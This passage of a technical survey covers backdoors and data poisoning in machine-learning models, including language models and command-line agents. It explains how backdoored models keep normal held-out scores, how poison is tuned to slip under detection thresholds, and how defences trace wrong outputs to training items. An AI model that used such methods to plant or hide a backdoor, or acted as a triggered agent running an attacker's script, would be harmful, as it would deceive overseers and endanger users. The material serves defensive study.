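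Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that choosing test inputs cleverly, instead of sampling them at random, can still fail completely when the attacker trains the model. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications and checks its accuracy on held-out applications. Meanwhile, the firm charges customers to tell them how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

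The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The firm trains an ordinary model and generates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
3. If the signature is valid, the model outputs whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise it outputs the ordinary model's answer.
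4. To trigger the backdoor, the firm signs the input with the secret key and writes the signature into details that hardly matter.

A simpler version with a checksum shows how small p can be. The backdoor fires if n yes-or-no properties of the input match a secret pattern, which happens by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 40, a hold-out set of a million inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing even one that triggers the backdoor. However, anyone who reads the model's code can find the checksum's pattern and use it. Signatures avoid this weakness because the model contains only the public key, which doesn't help anyone produce a valid signature.

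The theorem is that, for every training procedure, there is a backdoor of this kind that is "black-box undetectable". This means that no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the key length.) The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this unproven assumption.

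A hold-out score is a much weaker test than those the theorem covers, because it averages over inputs that the defender did not choose strategically. Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate, weaker notion of undetectability for testers who see only averages such as the expected loss. An ordinary backdoor with a rare trigger can nearly meet that definition without any cryptography.

A second theorem covers defenders who can read the whole model. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fixes a layer of random weights and trains only the layer after it. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. No efficient algorithm can detect this, even with the weights and the training data, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. This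 backdoor is replicable, because the trigger is the same change to every input and can be learned from one example.

### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem shows that data poisoning alone can plant an undetectable backdoor. The signature construction alters the model directly, and the other tampers with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can find traces of it in the model's internal representations.

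Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on poisoning. Suppose the rule that separates triggered from untriggered inputs enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training procedure that plants the backdoor must then learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution could learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret key was simple, and both stayed at chance when the key was hard to learn.

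This result is of limited help to a defender with an ordinary hold-out set because it requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, and when p = 0 the defender has none. Kaneko also says that reconstructing the rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

Backdoor detection also has an impossibility result, which does not rely on cryptography. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats detection as a statistical decision and proves that, without assumptions about the attack, no detector can work against every attacker unless the data can take very few different values. The paper stresses that detectors can still work in specific settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives an intuitive explanation: assumptions are needed because a trigger is fundamentally indistinguishable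 from other features in the training data. If every training image with a certain sticker is labelled "speed limit", the sticker is a very informative feature. The paper's method still removes poisoned examples successfully in many experiments by looking for unusually strong features.

The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues left several questions open about models that somebody else trained. These included whether a backdoor could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights, and whether their backdoor in the random weights could survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) addresses how to hide backdoors from readers of the weights in a wider range of models.

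A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of an input can cancel a trigger if the trigger is a small enough change and the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much the defender alters the inputs can use a larger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove all backdoors from a model by querying it, without access to its weights. The proof requires the true labels to follow, at least approximately, a function with a particular mathematical structure, so it does not cover every classifier.

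## What backdoored models score on held-out tests

In most published experiments, a backdoored model scores within a few percentage points of a clean one on inputs without the trigger, as the arithmetic in the previous section predicts. Larger differences tend to appear in single-class scores, or when the baseline is not a matched clean control.

### Digits and traffic signs

The measurements Gu and colleagues published in 2017 are now mostly of historical interest. They cover the case where an outside firm does all the training, which is when a user relies most heavily on a validation check. The attacker could change the training settings as well as the data, and sometimes had to change the settings for training to work.

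Gu and colleagues first tested handwritten digit recognition, where a network trained on clean data was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image. They trained 90 networks with the single-pixel trigger, one for each way of making one digit read as another. On clean images, the 90 networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the clean network's to 0.17 points above it. On triggered images, every one of them gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

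The standard test set for this task has 10,000 images, so the worst network made about 17 extra errors. That is weak evidence of tampering, since the largest of 90 differences would look fairly big by chance alone.

In another version, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one up. This worked on 99.4% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor. The number of misclassified clean 4s rose only from two to four.

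The second task was classifying US traffic signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. It was meant to make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The table gives accuracy on clean signs, with attack success in the last row.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
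| Stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed limits | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warnings | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits | | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The flower model has a slightly better average score than the honest model. But all three backdoored models do worse than the honest one on speed-limit signs, and the bomb model loses 12 points there while its average falls by only 2.9. This is probably not a coincidence, because speed limits are the attacker's target class. Perhaps the models had trouble learning to put stop signs with stickers in the same class as real speed-limit signs. A check that compared each class with an honest model would have had a good chance of rejecting the bomb model. The smaller falls could be due to chance, depending on how many speed-limit signs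 the test set contains.

The user has only a target accuracy, with no honestly trained model for comparison. Gu and colleagues suggest the target could come from knowledge of the field, a simpler model trained in-house, or an agreement with the firm. With a target of 88%, the user would accept the yellow-square and flower models but reject the bomb model, and with a target of 85% would accept all three.

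When the yellow square instead made the model choose a wrong class at random, its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the square. The honest model also did worse on signs with the square, at 82.0% instead of 90.0%, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. Of the drop from 90.0% to 1.3%, the backdoor therefore accounts for about 81 points and the square's effect on the honest model for the other 8.

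Gu and colleagues also retrained the final layers of the backdoored US model on clean Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded it might. The retrained model was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for one built from a clean US network, so a user choosing between them by validation accuracy would have picked the backdoored model. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model built from the clean network.

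This backdoor was fairly weak, but the attacker could strengthen it. Some neurons in the US model responded only when the sticker was present, and the attacker could multiply the weights feeding into them before releasing the model:

| Accuracy with the weights multiplied by | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Swedish signs | 74.9% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 59.4% |
| Signs with the trigger | 61.6% | 49.7% | 45.1% | 30.8% |

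On clean signs, the model scored 1.4 points below the honest one with a multiplier of 10 and 13 points below with a multiplier of 100. A validation gate would therefore have limited the multiplier the attacker could use for this backdoor, but could not have ruled the backdoor out.

### Language models poisoned in pretraining

An attacker who only plants documents on the web has much less control. Souly and colleagues tested this case in October 2025 by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more data. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger.

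Each model continued 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger. The backdoor's effect was measured as the trigger's increase in the perplexity of the continuations, a number that rises when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 did not produce a working backdoor. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

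Souly and colleagues' benchmark scores come from a separate experiment on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers also released versions saved during training. They took the version from step 142,000 of 143,000 and trained it for 5 steps on poisoned data, then 995 steps on clean data. The planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. The original model was trained for the same total number of steps, which makes it a good control.

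| Benchmark | Original, published score | Original, tested again | Backdoored | Difference in points (last two columns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 33.1% | 32.9% | 32.6% | −0.3 |
| ARC Easy | 68.6% | 68.5% | 68.7% | +0.2 |
| LAMBADA | 68.9% | 68.8% | 69.1% | +0.3 |
| LogiQA | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.0% | −1.0 |
| PIQA | 76.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% | −0.2 |
| SciQ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
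| WinoGrande | 63.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0 |
| HellaSwag | | 49.6% | 49.7% | +0.1 |

The published SciQ score of 99.1% looks like a misprint for 91.1%, because the paper reports a difference of zero between that score and the retest. If 99.1% were correct, the backdoored model would appear to have lost more than seven points.

The largest difference, one point on LogiQA, means little. LogiQA offers four answers per question, and both models score below the 25% that guessing would give. Testing the same clean model twice produced a bigger gap on that benchmark, 1.5 points. The average over all eight benchmarks is 59.0% for both models. (An unchanged average can still hide a benchmark that moves, as Hughes, Xing and colleagues found with a test of truthfulness in *ToxScreen* (2026).)

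However, the backdoor had partly faded by the time of the test. Attack success was high right after the poisoned steps, then declined slowly during the clean ones. Souly and colleagues call what remained "somewhat successful". The table therefore does not show how the model would have scored when the backdoor was strongest.

### Near-trigger accuracy

Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a lookalike trigger on which the model still behaves normally. An attacker wants it to be high, because a backdoor that also fires on lookalikes is easier to discover by accident.

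In the Pythia experiments, clean accuracy did not change, because the models never switched language without a trigger or near-trigger. Near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat after training steps that contained only poison, so the models had at first learned a looser rule than the attacker intended. During further clean training it soon returned to almost 100%, while attack success declined much more slowly. Poison early in training can therefore leave a more precise backdoor, which Souly and colleagues point out is harder to detect. In other runs that mixed poisoned and clean examples, near-trigger accuracy did not fall.

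A defender cannot easily use this measure to search for an unknown backdoor, because making a lookalike requires knowing the trigger. It supplements a validation result by indicating how closely an ordinary input would have to resemble the trigger to make the model misbehave.

### How the baseline changes the result

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, on 1,000 examples. In the poisoned version of this dataset, 100 examples trained the model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The poisoned model complied with 96% of such requests. It refused all harmful requests that had no trigger and 93% of those that had a lookalike trigger.

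They compared it with the original model and with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison, using 100 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

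The poisoned model scored 20 points lower than the original on ARC Easy and 30 points lower on ARC Challenge. A gate that used the original as its reference would have rejected both the poisoned model and the clean fine-tune. On ARC Easy, the poisoned model scored 25 points higher than the clean fine-tune.

Neither difference is a sign of the backdoor. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, so both models had become less likely to answer with a letter. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model kept more of its abilities because its training data were more varied. Its refusal rate on harmless questions was 10 points higher, which could easily be chance with 100 questions per model. Souly and colleagues also tested only one poisoned model on these benchmarks, so the size of its advantage may not be typical.

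### Command-line agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent example of a dangerous backdoor in a model that scores normally on clean tests. They trained models to act as command-line agents, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. All later training, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, used clean data.

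The planted command downloads a script from the attacker and runs it. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in a request from somebody at that company. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to insert. Hu and colleagues tested the agents on about 1,000 new requests for each trigger, with 32 attempts at each request. These are the results for the finished agents with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

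| Trigger | Planted command in a single attempt | Planted command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the second column, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The first column is closer to the attack success rate in other studies. If every request with the file path had the same 50.9% chance of producing the command at each attempt, virtually all of them would produce it within 32 attempts. Only 92.7% did, so a few requests hardly ever set off the backdoor.

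After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. Two facts weaken this as evidence of stealth. First, the poisoned figure is an average over 12 models, half of which were trained on a poison that barely worked. Finished agents trained on that poison wrote the planted command on only 3.2% of requests in 32 attempts, even with the file-path trigger. Second, pretrained models have not yet learned to act as agents. With the more effective poison and the file-path trigger, the backdoor at this stage fired on 30.2% of requests in 32 attempts, and the three training runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

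The finished agents' scores are more useful because the backdoor works well at that stage. On 300 clean command-line tasks, the agents with the more effective poison got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, against 64.6% for the clean agent. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, against 11.9%. The gaps are about eight tasks and one task out of 300. There was only one clean agent, so it is unclear from this comparison how much its scores would vary between training runs.

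None of the finished agents wrote the planted command on these 300 tasks. On another set of 1,000 tasks without the trigger, they wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts, or about 19 outputs in 32,000. That would be too few to show up in an accuracy score, but a defender who searched the outputs for commands that download and run a script could find them.

The choice of test tasks matters more for the file-path trigger than for the rare characters. A public test set is unlikely to contain paths with that company's name, but a set drawn from the company's own work might contain many. The trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so a test could activate the backdoor without including the exact paths the attacker used.

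The backdoor was stronger in larger models. The file-path trigger produced the command within 32 attempts on 13.1% of requests in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. Clean scores stayed close to those of the unpoisoned models at each size. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce gibberish, but that number had no measurable effect here. In the one 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare-character trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on the behaviour and on the training that follows, so 250 is not a general threshold.

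### A medical model that fails without a trigger

Standard tests can also miss a narrow failure that needs no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the language models' training data with medical misinformation. This attack is targeted in the sense used here because it aims at certain medical topics, and anyone who asks about them may get a harmful answer.

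The paper's supplement describes seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, one trained on clean data and six on data that was 0.5% or 1% poison. There were also models with 4 billion parameters. To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand.

The clean tests included MedQA (1,273 questions from medical licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 questions from entrance exams), and three smaller medical sets of 265 to 500 questions each. Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the list, so the researchers averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the choices. This removes one source of error but does not change which subjects the questions cover.

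The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, although replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made harmful output more likely. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's figure for vaccine misinformation, a 4.8% increase in harmful content after replacing one million of 100 billion tokens. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same level of poisoning.

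One of these figures is an increase and the other is a share, so they can both be right. If the increase is in percentage points, the clean model's own rate of harmful answers was a little over 2%, and the poison roughly tripled it. If the increase is relative, the clean model's rate was already close to 7%, and the poison made little difference. In both cases the 7% includes the clean model's own rate, so it does not measure the effect of the attack alone.

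The benchmarks probably contain too few relevant questions to show such an effect. If 1% of MedQA were about vaccines, that would be 13 questions, and a poisoned model that answered those wrong 5 percentage points more often would lose less than one question on average. The format may also matter, because choosing from a list that includes the right answer is different from writing advice freely. A model of this size probably also gets many of the exam questions wrong before any poisoning, so it has fewer correct answers to lose.

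A defender could find this failure by asking the model to write about vaccines and checking the output. The defender would have to guess the topic, but that is much easier than guessing a secret trigger. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful content on unrelated medical subjects, which the attack did not target.

Alber and colleagues' defence checks the content of the model's output. Another language model, GPT-4, extracts medical claims from a passage, each as two concepts and the relationship between them. The system then looks up each claim in a database of 416,302 established relationships and flags those it cannot match. This caught 91.9% of harmful content. Defenders can use it without knowing which topics the attacker chose, though a true claim missing from the database would presumably raise a false alarm.

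### What these experiments leave out

The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest deployed models are far bigger. Hu and colleagues expect those to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success was still rising with model size in their tests, but they say they lacked the pretraining budget to confirm this. Souly and colleagues backdoored one large commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch language on more than 80% of triggered questions, whether the data set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. This shows that fine-tuning can backdoor a large model, but the experiment did not test the effect of poison in its pretraining data.

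Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a simulation, they trained the backdoored Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and attack success fell almost to zero. But those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a defender who does not know what the attacker planted could not choose them so well. Hu and colleagues' experiments are more realistic here because their post-training was not designed to remove the backdoor.

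The planted behaviours were mostly simple ones, such as gibberish, a change of language or a fixed command. Researchers choose these partly because they are easy to measure. Hu and colleagues did not test a backdoor that adapts its commands to the computer it is running on, or one that adds subtle security flaws to whatever code the agent is editing. Learning these more complicated behaviours may or may not disturb a model's ordinary behaviour more than learning simple ones.

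The published results probably also reflect some selection. Researchers who want to demonstrate a stealthy backdoor have reason to adjust the attack until the clean scores look normal, and Gu and colleagues' attacker could change the training settings for the same purpose. An attacker who has one chance to plant documents on the web can't make such adjustments. The experiments show that a backdoored model can pass a clean test, but they don't reliably indicate what share of real attempts would pass.

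The final table compares the main results. For Hu and colleagues, the attack figures are for the file-path trigger and the more effective poison. Their clean scores are averages that also include models with the other trigger and, after pretraining, the other kind of poison.

| Study | Model and clean test | Clean control | Poisoned model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Digits, every triggered digit read as the next | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
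| Gu and colleagues | US traffic signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Gu and colleagues | US traffic signs, bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | US traffic signs, flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Souly and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B, average of eight benchmarks | 59.0% | 59.0% | High after poisoning, lower when tested |
| Souly and colleagues | Llama 8B, average of three benchmarks | 49.7% | 66.0% | 96% |
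| Hu and colleagues | 4B model after pretraining, average of five benchmarks | 58.3% | 58.5% | 3.8% per attempt, 30.2% in 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues | 4B finished agent, whole command correct | 11.9% | 11.5% | 50.9% per attempt, 92.7% in 32 attempts |
| Alber and colleagues | Medical models, standard medical benchmarks | Baseline | Matches the baseline | No trigger; over 7% of answers incorrect with 0.001% poison |

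## Tracing a known wrong output back to the training items

Once someone notices a suspicious mistake by the model, the defender can measure each training item's effect on that mistake instead of on average accuracy. The defender can still train with and without an item, as in RONI, but checks only that output.

### Target-aware RONI

Suciu and colleagues proposed this change in 2018 and called it target-aware RONI, or tRONI. The defender starts with the misclassified input, known as the target, and its correct label. Like the iterative variant of RONI, tRONI needs no clean data set and goes through the training items repeatedly with stricter and stricter thresholds. It tests each item q as follows:

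1. Sample n small subsets of the training data, leaving out items already rejected. Use only subsets whose models classify the target correctly.
2. Add q to each subset and train n new models.
3. Count the new models that misclassify the target.
4. Reject q if their share of the n models exceeds the current threshold.

All the models classify the target correctly before q is added to the training data, so each one that misclassifies it afterwards counts towards q's negative impact. If n is 10 and four of the new models misclassify the target, q has a negative impact of 40%.

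In the SpamBayes example, a single poison message changed the label of a triggered spam message from "spam" to "unsure". If a user reports the triggered message, the defender can use it as the target for tRONI, which should then measure a large impact from the poison message.

tRONI still adds only one item at a time. If a backdoor needs dozens of poison items, as in the neural networks discussed earlier, adding one to a clean subset will not make the model misclassify a triggered target. The sampled subsets may already contain some poison, but probably not much. If 77 poison items are spread through the data and each subset contains 1% of it, a subset has 0.77 poison items on average.

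### The test against StingRay

Suciu and colleagues tested tRONI against their own attack, StingRay, which is a targeted attack without a trigger. In one of their four applications, the attacker has written a malicious Android app and wants the Drebin malware detector to classify it as harmless. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a harmless app that already resembles the malicious one.
2. Copy about ten features of the malicious app into it, such as permissions or web addresses.
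3. Estimate how much the altered app would change the detector's answer for the target on its own, and discard it if the effect is too large.
4. Repeat until a detector trained with the altered apps misclassifies the target, or until there are 425 of them.

Each altered app carries a different random selection of the target's features, so together they train the detector to treat those features as harmless. The attacker cannot choose the labels, which come from antivirus programs. Suciu and colleagues therefore submitted altered apps to a scanning service. Among those built from apps that the service still considered harmless, it rated 89% as harmless.

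The other applications were an image classifier, a system that predicts from Twitter posts which software flaws criminals will exploit, and a system that predicts data breaches at companies. The table gives performance as a fraction of the clean model's.

| Task | Attacks that succeeded | Average poison items | Performance after attack | Attacks fixed by RONI | Attacks fixed by tRONI | Performance after tRONI |
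|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% | 16 | 0.97 | Too costly to run | Too costly to run | |
| Malware | 50% | 77 | 0.99 | 0% | 15% | 0.98 |
| Exploit prediction | 6% | 7 | 1.00 | 0% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Breach prediction | 34% | 18 | 0.98 | Timed out | 20% | 0.96 |

The malware results for the two defences cover only the 97 successful attacks on which RONI did not time out, and tRONI fixed about 15 of them.

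Observing the target clearly helped, since RONI fixed none of the attacks on malware detection or exploit prediction. But tRONI still left most of the attacks in place. Its best result was on exploit prediction, where it fixed 40% of the attacks but reduced the model's performance by a third, whereas the attacks had not reduced it. Only 268 of the 4,140 software flaws in that data set had a known exploit, so wrongly discarding even a few of these examples may have caused much of this loss.

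Suciu and colleagues give two reasons why tRONI did better on exploit prediction than on malware. The exploit prediction attacks used few poison items, and the attacker could change only the features that came from Twitter, which made each item's measured impact larger. On breach prediction, tRONI did worse than a defence that did not use the target. That defence trains separate models on data from different periods and identifies suspicious training items by a vote among the models. It fixed 55% of the attacks while leaving performance at 0.91, but it needs reliable dates for the training data and assumes that an attack affects only a few periods.

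### The contest over thresholds

In step 3 of StingRay, the attacker runs much the same test as tRONI. Suciu and colleagues set the attacker's limit on impact at 50% for the three applications other than images. If the attacker's estimates were exact, a tRONI threshold of 50% would catch none of the poisoned items. A threshold of 20% would catch those with an impact between 20% and 50%, along with more clean items, but the attacker could respond by lowering the limit to 20%.

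Both versions of RONI caught some items that the attacker had expected to pass, because the attacker estimates impact on a sample of the data and sometimes gets a figure that is too low. The attacker can leave a larger safety margin by making each item weaker, but then needs more of them. Most of the failed attacks on the malware detector had already reached the limit of 425 poison items, so a strict threshold could mean that some targets require more items than the attacker can add.

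### Training on random subsets

Since poison items often work only in combination, Lin and colleagues measure the effect of each item in the company of many different selections of the others. For a suspicious output, let U(S) be the score that a model trained on subset S gives to the wrong label. They define an item's average marginal effect as

average marginal effect of i = average of [U(S with i) − U(S without i)] over random subsets S

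The subsets vary in size because nobody knows in advance at what size an item will matter. In the invented example from the earlier calculation, the attacker plants 250 items, and the backdoor needs at least 150 of them to work. Removing one item from the full data therefore has no effect. If each item enters a subset with a probability of 60%, the average subset contains 150 poison items. Many subsets are then close to the threshold, and adding one more poison item raises the chance that the backdoor works by about 5 percentage points. With a probability of 90%, the subsets would contain about 225 poison items, and adding one would again make no difference.

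Calculating this average separately for every item would take far too many models. Lin and colleagues estimate all the effects together:

1. Pick an inclusion probability, and put each training item in the subset with that probability.
2. Train a model on the subset and record its score for the wrong label on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with many subsets.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the score from which items were present. Use a form called LASSO, which sets most of the items' estimated effects to zero.
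5. Add a random decoy for each item and estimate its effect in the same way. Select only items whose estimates exceed those of their decoys by a sufficient margin.

If every item has a 50% chance of inclusion, the estimate for an item is roughly the average score of models trained with it minus the average score of models trained without it. Every model contributes to the estimate for every item. The defender can reuse the models to trace another suspicious output, since the choice of subsets does not depend on the first one. The decoys do not correspond to any real data and cannot affect the models, so their estimates show how large an effect can appear by chance.

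The table shows the results for backdoors with a trigger, such as a red square on a photograph. Precision is the share of selected items that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the method selected. To save time, Lin and colleagues trained some of the subset models by fine-tuning the full model instead of starting from scratch.

| Data | Poison | Subset models | Approximate number of models | Precision | Recall |
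|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | From scratch | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 of 50,000 images | Fine-tuned | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | From scratch | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 of 49,970 images | Fine-tuned | 15,000 | 99% | 65% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 of 5,025 sources | Fine-tuned | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Amazon reviews | 11 of 1,000 sources | Fine-tuned | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

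Almost everything the method selected was poison, so a defender would discard little clean data. The lower recall figures are more of a problem, because 54% recall leaves 23 of the 50 poison images in the training set. Those could be enough to keep the backdoor working, since it survived the random removal of half the training set. The defender might therefore have to remove the selected items, retrain and trace the output again.

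The method can also separate several attacks on the same model. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues planted three backdoors with different triggers, using 20 poisoned images for each. When the method was given an output caused by one trigger, 96–97% of the images it selected came from that attack. Another method, which looks for outliers, put nearly all the poisoned images in one group, along with many clean ones.

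The main drawback is the number of models the defender has to train. Lin and colleagues prove that this number needs to grow only in proportion to k × log N, where N is the number of items and k is the number of items that matter. This is much better than growing in proportion to N, but k can be large. If an attacker has planted 250 documents among 10 million, the defender would have to train about 93,000 models, using the constant from the first row of Lin and colleagues' table. That is infeasible for a large language model.

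Grouping the data by source reduces the number of models needed. In another test, Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups by date and planted poison in two of the groups. Their method first estimated each group's effect, then the effect of each reviewer in the suspicious groups. With about 1,500 models, it found 60% of the poison at nearly 100% precision, while the ungrouped version had not yet found any.

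### Renormalised influence

Influence estimates avoid this retraining by using gradients from a single training run, but they often miss poison. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) explain in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that standard estimates multiply an item's influence by the size of its gradient, which is tiny when the model already predicts the item's label with confidence. Networks tend to learn a trigger quickly because it is a simple and reliable clue to the label, so the poisoned items then have a very low loss and appear to have almost no influence.

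Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four standard influence estimators on an easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, to which they added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". The networks classified every new zero as an aeroplane, which they could only have learned from those 150 examples. Yet none of the estimators consistently ranked even five of those examples as the most influential for a new zero.

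One of the four, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved during training. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on training item i, g is the gradient for the suspicious output and η is the learning rate, the version that checks every item at every saved copy calculates

influence of i = sum over saved copies of η × (gᵢ · g)

The dot product is large if training on the item pushes the model towards the suspicious output, but also if the item's gradient is simply long. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide by the lengths:

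renormalised influence of i = sum over saved copies of η × (gᵢ · g) ÷ (|gᵢ| × |g|)

Suppose a model has two parameters and g is (1, 0). A poisoned item that the model has already learned might have the gradient (0.01, 0), and an unusual clean item might have (0.5, 2). TracIn scores them 0.01 and 0.5, so the clean item looks 50 times as influential. If we divide each score by the lengths of g and the item's gradient, the scores become 1 and 0.24, and the poisoned item ranks first.

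This version is called GAS, for gradient aggregated similarity. A second version, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately. In one of the paper's image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so without this step they could outweigh the other layers.

To remove an attack, the defender discards the training items with unusually high influence on the suspicious output, retrains the model, and repeats until that output is correct. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on two kinds of backdoor. In the first, a burst of white noise at the start of a recording made a speech recogniser label each digit as the next one up. In the second, changing a few pixels or adding faint noise made an image classifier label cars as dogs or aeroplanes as birds.

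| Backdoor | Method | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | GAS | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Speech | GAS-L | 98.1% | 0.17% | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| Images | GAS | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | 11.9% |
| Images | GAS-L | 92.3% | 0.73% | 90.5% | 6.7% |

The last column covers all triggered inputs, although the defender traced only one. The attack's success on the traced input is always zero, because the procedure continues until the model gets that input right. Tracing one failure was therefore enough to disable most of the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the image test with GAS, the defender discarded about 131 of the 150 poisoned images and 49 clean ones.

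Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method may miss an attack if there are very few poison items, or so many, such as 10% of the data, that they no longer stand out. An attacker could also try to make the poison look less influential. In one test, the attacker added the trigger only to images that naturally had little influence on the target. GAS still ranked the poison well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.93, where 1 means that every poisoned item ranks above every clean one. This was 7% lower than without the evasion.

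A stronger attacker designed the poison in a targeted attack to have a large effect but a low GAS score. This lowered the ranking score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and made the attack less successful. However, the attacker could only approximate GAS, because the true score depends on the whole course of training.

### Language models fine-tuned on poisoned data

Tracing a wrong label in an image classifier is relatively simple because there is only one output to explain. A language model's answer may contain hundreds of words, of which only a few are wrong. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether tracing works can depend on what is measured in the answer.

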